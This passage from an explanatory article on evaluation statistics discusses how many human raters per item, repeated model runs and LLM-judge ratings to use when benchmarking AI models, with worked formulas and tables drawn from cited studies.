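A compromise is to collect a second answer for a random subset of the tasks. If the 32 responses cover 28 tasks, four of which get two answers, the standard error is 0.095 instead of 0.091. Four pairs give only a rough estimate of σ², but in a study with a thousand tasks, a hundred pairs would give a useful one with a similarly small loss of precision.

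### Studies that recommend many raters

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) argues that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. It summarizes work by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology.

The work began with a simulator for comparing two AI models with human judgments, which Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) described in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. They simulated tests with 1,000 items and five responses per item from people and from each model. They then checked how close the *p*-value from a single test came to the true one, using eight measures of performance and six ways of resampling the data.

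The best resampling method overall was the cluster bootstrap, which redrew items and kept all five responses to each. When the two models were equally good, its *p*-value was off by 0.006. Redrawing the responses as well gave an error of 0.021, and the three methods that used one response per item gave errors of 0.04 to 0.05. (Each figure is for the measure that suited that method best.) These results are a good reason to use all available responses. Wein and colleagues never varied the number of items or the number of responses per item, so the results cannot show whether five responses per item are better than one response to each of five times as many items.

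Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) did vary them in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted the simulator to seven data sets, including product reviews and tweets that people had rated for offensiveness or hate speech. Model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the people, and Model B drew from that distribution with the mean on each item shifted by a random amount between −ε and ε. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of responses per source that gave a significant difference.

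With ε = 0.1 and the average absolute error as the measure, the required total ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 responses. The best result came with 100 responses per item on six of the seven data sets, and with 10 on the other, a hate speech data set. For the toxicity data, 2,000 responses meant 20 comments with 100 ratings each. Smaller differences between the models required much larger samples. On the toxicity data, 500 responses were enough when ε was 0.2, but 10,000 were necessary when it was 0.05.

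In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to categorical responses, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They simulated totals from 100 to 50,000 responses, with up to 500 per item. Their measures included *accuracy*, the share of items on which a model's most common response matches the people's, and *total variation*, the distance between the model's and the people's distributions of responses. The table shows the smallest total that separated the models in one set of simulations and the number of responses per item that worked best at that total.

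| Data | Accuracy: total | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total | Total variation: per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

So the recommendation to use many raters depends on the measure. For accuracy, one or two responses per item were best on four of the five data sets, so Korn and Welty advise adding items when the aim is to match a majority vote.

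### Why other measures need more answers

None of these measures is a plain mean of the responses. In Homan and colleagues' simulation, comparing plain means would show almost no difference between the models, because model B's shifts are equally likely to be up or down and so cancel out across items. Absolute errors do not cancel out, but noise increases them for both models.

In a hypothetical example, people and two models rate the same items, and single ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each source. Model A's true mean equals the people's on every item, while Model B's is 0.05 higher on half of the items and 0.05 lower on the rest. The table compares two ways to use 1,000 ratings from each source, assuming normally distributed noise and independent errors for the two models.

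| Design | Measured error, A | Measured error, B | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 0.2257 | 0.2292 | 0.0035 | 0.0077 |
| 10 items, 100 ratings each | 0.0226 | 0.0509 | 0.0283 | 0.0100 |

Model A's true error is zero, but it appears to be 0.23 when each item has only one rating. This noise hides most of the difference between the models, so ten items with 100 ratings each are much better than 1,000 items with one rating each.

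The ten items are enough only because model B is wrong by the same amount on all of them. If its errors were confined to one item in 20, ten random items would include none of them about 60% of the time. The published simulations share this feature to some extent. Homan and colleagues shifted model B on every item. The last row of the *Forest vs Tree* table, with 250 responses and 240 per item, covers a single tweet, which can separate two models only if they differ on nearly every tweet. Real models often fail on particular kinds of item, and a test needs many items to find those failures. Pandita and colleagues say they could not afford to check their results with newly collected data.

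Another reason to treat the exact numbers with caution is that Homan and colleagues assume responses to different items are independent. When Pandita and colleagues later tracked raters across items in the chatbot safety data, the best number of ratings per conversation for absolute error rose from 40 to 100.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best split between items and repeated calls to an AI judge, counting only the calls as a cost. Even though items are free, the best design can include several repeats per item, because part of the noise in that problem is quadratic and so falls faster than in proportion to the number of repeats.

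### Majority votes

The plain mean over tasks is unbiased with any number of answers per task, but a majority vote among a few people is biased. Suppose that 60% of people can solve each task. The true share of tasks that most people can solve is then 100%. If researchers ask five people per task, a majority will succeed on only 68% of tasks on average. With 25 people per task, a majority will succeed on 85%.

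Adding tasks does not help. With five people on each of 1,000 tasks, the estimate would be close to 68%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the interval would be far below 100%.

The trouble comes from tasks near the 50% line. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) describes the same trouble with labeling training problems as too hard when an AI model's success rate is at or below a threshold. An unchanged problem can get the label in one evaluation and not in the next. How often this happens depends on the number of sampled answers and on how many problems are close to the threshold.

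Single responses still worked well for accuracy in the *Forest vs Tree* simulations. With one response from each source, accuracy is a plain mean of matches and mismatches across items, so spreading the responses over more items is best. In one simulation with 2,500 responses on toxic comments, the better model scored higher in 86% of tests with one response per item, 65% with 10, and only 41% with 100. Taking the majority of many responses corrected most of the worse model's random errors, and the tests had fewer items left to separate the two models.

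Single responses can thus be good for *comparing* models by accuracy and bad for *estimating* how often a model agrees with the true majority.

### The 80th percentile of 20 attempts

High percentiles have the same kind of bias. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recruited 517 people for AutumnBench, a set of 129 problems about small grid worlds. A person or AI model explores a world freely, then has to predict hidden parts of it, notice a changed rule or reach a goal. Each person attempted five problems, which gave 20 human attempts per problem.

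The responses varied widely, and Warrier and colleagues thought this often reflected effort more than ability. To represent an engaged person, they took the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem and called the result "human" performance. Each AI model had one attempt per problem.

On two of the three kinds of problem, an attempt scores either 1 or 0. The 80th percentile is then 1 if more than a fifth of the attempts succeed. The table shows the expected "human" score for two invented sets of problems. (Software differs in how it treats a share of exactly one fifth; the table counts it as 0.)

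| Attempts per problem | 30% of people can solve each problem | 15% of people can solve each problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

An AI model with a 30% chance on every problem in the first set would average 0.30 with one attempt each, while people with the same chance would score 0.76. Warrier and colleagues found that people outperformed all five models on every type of task. Typical people may well outperform them too, but the size of the reported gap depends partly on the percentile and the number of attempts. The human score is also a composite, since the high scores on different problems can come from different people.

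The spread of the 129 percentile scores still gives a usable standard error if the target is the score that this procedure would produce on other problems with 20 attempts each, though it would need a small adjustment because each person attempted five problems. It doesn't measure the distance to the true 80th percentile or to an average person's performance. Researchers would need many more attempts per problem to estimate the true 80th percentile, and a plain mean to estimate an average person's performance. They could address low effort without changing the summary statistic by screening out people who don't try, using a rule set in advance.

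### People and an AI on the same tasks

When people and an AI model attempt the same tasks, the quantity of interest is usually the difference between their averages. An easy set of tasks raises both averages, so part of the chance variation from the choice of tasks cancels in the difference.

Let θᵢ be the people's true mean on task *i* and φᵢ the AI model's. The difference between the two observed means on that task has three sources of variance: the true difference θᵢ − φᵢ, which varies from task to task, the noise in *m* human responses, and the noise in *k* runs of the model. If the noise on the two sides is independent, the variance of the average difference over *n* tasks is

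(τ_D² + σ²/*m* + σ_A²/*k*)/*n*,

where σ_A² is the model's within-task variance and

τ_D² = Var(θᵢ − φᵢ) = τ² + τ_A² − 2Cov(θᵢ, φᵢ).

If a hard task lowers both means by the same amount, θᵢ − φᵢ is the same for every task, so τ_D² is zero. If people and the model find different tasks hard, the covariance is small, so taking the difference removes little of the between-task variance.

The analyst doesn't have to estimate these parts. Subtracting one mean from the other on each task gives *n* differences, and their sample variance divided by *n* estimates the whole expression. Suppose an AI model attempted each of the eight tasks four times:

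| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, successes out of 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI, successes out of 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference in task means | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

People average 0.094 more than the model. The differences have a sample variance of 0.106, so the standard error is √(0.106/8) = 0.115. Ignoring the pairing and combining the separate standard errors of the two task means would give 0.196.

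Noise makes up 0.076 of the 0.106, which leaves about 0.031 for τ_D², less than a third of τ². If a task costs as much as ten human responses and model runs are cheap enough to repeat many times, the best number of human responses per task is therefore √(10 × 0.167/0.031), or about 7 instead of 4. If tasks are free, one response per task is still best.

Pairing by task does nothing about shared respondents, whose average skill shifts the human side of every difference but not the AI side.

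### Comparing AI models with each other

Wang measured the two kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of AI models. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from each model's varying answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers. This is probably because developers train models in similar ways on similar data, so models with similar overall scores tend to do badly on the same questions.

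Averaging repeated answers is therefore very effective in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the analyst used one answer per question and ignored the pairing. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Exceptions can occur when a low sampling setting makes a model's answers less varied, because a larger share of the noise then comes from the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions caused more noise than the variation in answers at a low setting, and less at a high one. The total noise hardly changed.

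Wang's result applies to benchmarks where the number of questions is fixed, so only answers can be added, and another answer from a model costs little. It is consistent with the rule that one answer per question is best when additional questions cost nothing.

The result applies only partly to human answers. Answers within a task can be noisy, as those for *Humanity's First Exam* are. But the cancellation that Wang found depends on similarity between models, and people and models may find different tasks hard, which would fit Keller and colleagues' results. In that case τ_D² can be large, and extra human answers per task cannot reduce it. Comparisons between two groups of people, such as people with and without an AI assistant, should benefit more, because both groups probably struggle with many of the same tasks.

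### Using machine ratings to stretch a small human sample

AI systems can rate work cheaply, which gives researchers another way to cover more tasks. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an AI judge rate all *N* items and people rate a random subset of *n*. The estimate is the judge's average rating over all the items, plus the average of the human rating minus the judge's rating over the subset. This second term corrects the judge's bias, so the estimate stays valid even when the judge's ratings are systematically too high.

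Let *v* be the variance of the human ratings and ρ² the share of it that the machine's ratings predict. Kim's formula for the variance of the estimate can be rearranged as

*v*[ρ²/*N* + (1 − ρ²)/*n*].

More machine ratings reduce only the predictable part of the variance, so reducing the rest takes more human ratings. Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and the predictable share of the variance, ρ², is 0.70. With 2,000 machine ratings, the study needs 65 human ratings, and adding more machine ratings can't bring that below 200 × 0.30 = 60. When ρ² is only 0.1, machine ratings hardly help. Matching the precision of 100 human ratings would still take 95 human ratings with 200 machine ratings, or 92 with 400.

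Disagreement between people limits ρ². A machine can predict that a piece of work is good, but it can't predict whether the next randomly chosen rater will be strict. For single human ratings, ρ² therefore cannot exceed the intraclass correlation, which is 0.37 in the eight-task example and below 0.2 for *Humanity's First Exam*. If people give *m* ratings to each of *n* items, the best possible variance is

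τ²/*N* + σ²/(*nm*).

Even perfect machine predictions reduce only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For the eight tasks with four answers each, accurate predictions for 800 tasks would lower the standard error from 0.132 to 0.073, almost the same as the fixed-task standard error. Lowering it further would require more human answers.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the best share of items to send to people. It depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of rating and on how large the machine's errors are compared with the variance of the human ratings. The calculation is like the one for tasks and responses. If a machine rating costs *c*_g and a human rating *c*_h, the best share is

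√[*c*_g(1 − ρ²)/(*c*_hρ²)],

up to a maximum of 1. When a human rating costs 100 times as much as a machine rating, people should rate about 7% of the items if ρ² is 0.70 and 20% if it is 0.20.

Kim also considers machines that are more reliable on some items than others. In one case with 1,000 items, the machine predicted human ratings well on half of them (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly on the other half (ρ² = 0.3). With the best split, matching 200 human ratings took 94, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. A badly chosen split needed 195. Across the cases Kim examined, the best split reduced the number of human ratings by at most 12.9% compared with sending the same share of each group to people.

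Researchers must estimate ρ² from a pilot study before using any of these formulas. If the pilot overestimates ρ², they will collect too few human ratings and the standard error will be larger than planned. They must also choose the items that people rate at random, or at least with known selection probabilities. If people rate only the items that are easiest to judge, the correction for the machine's bias will be wrong for the rest.
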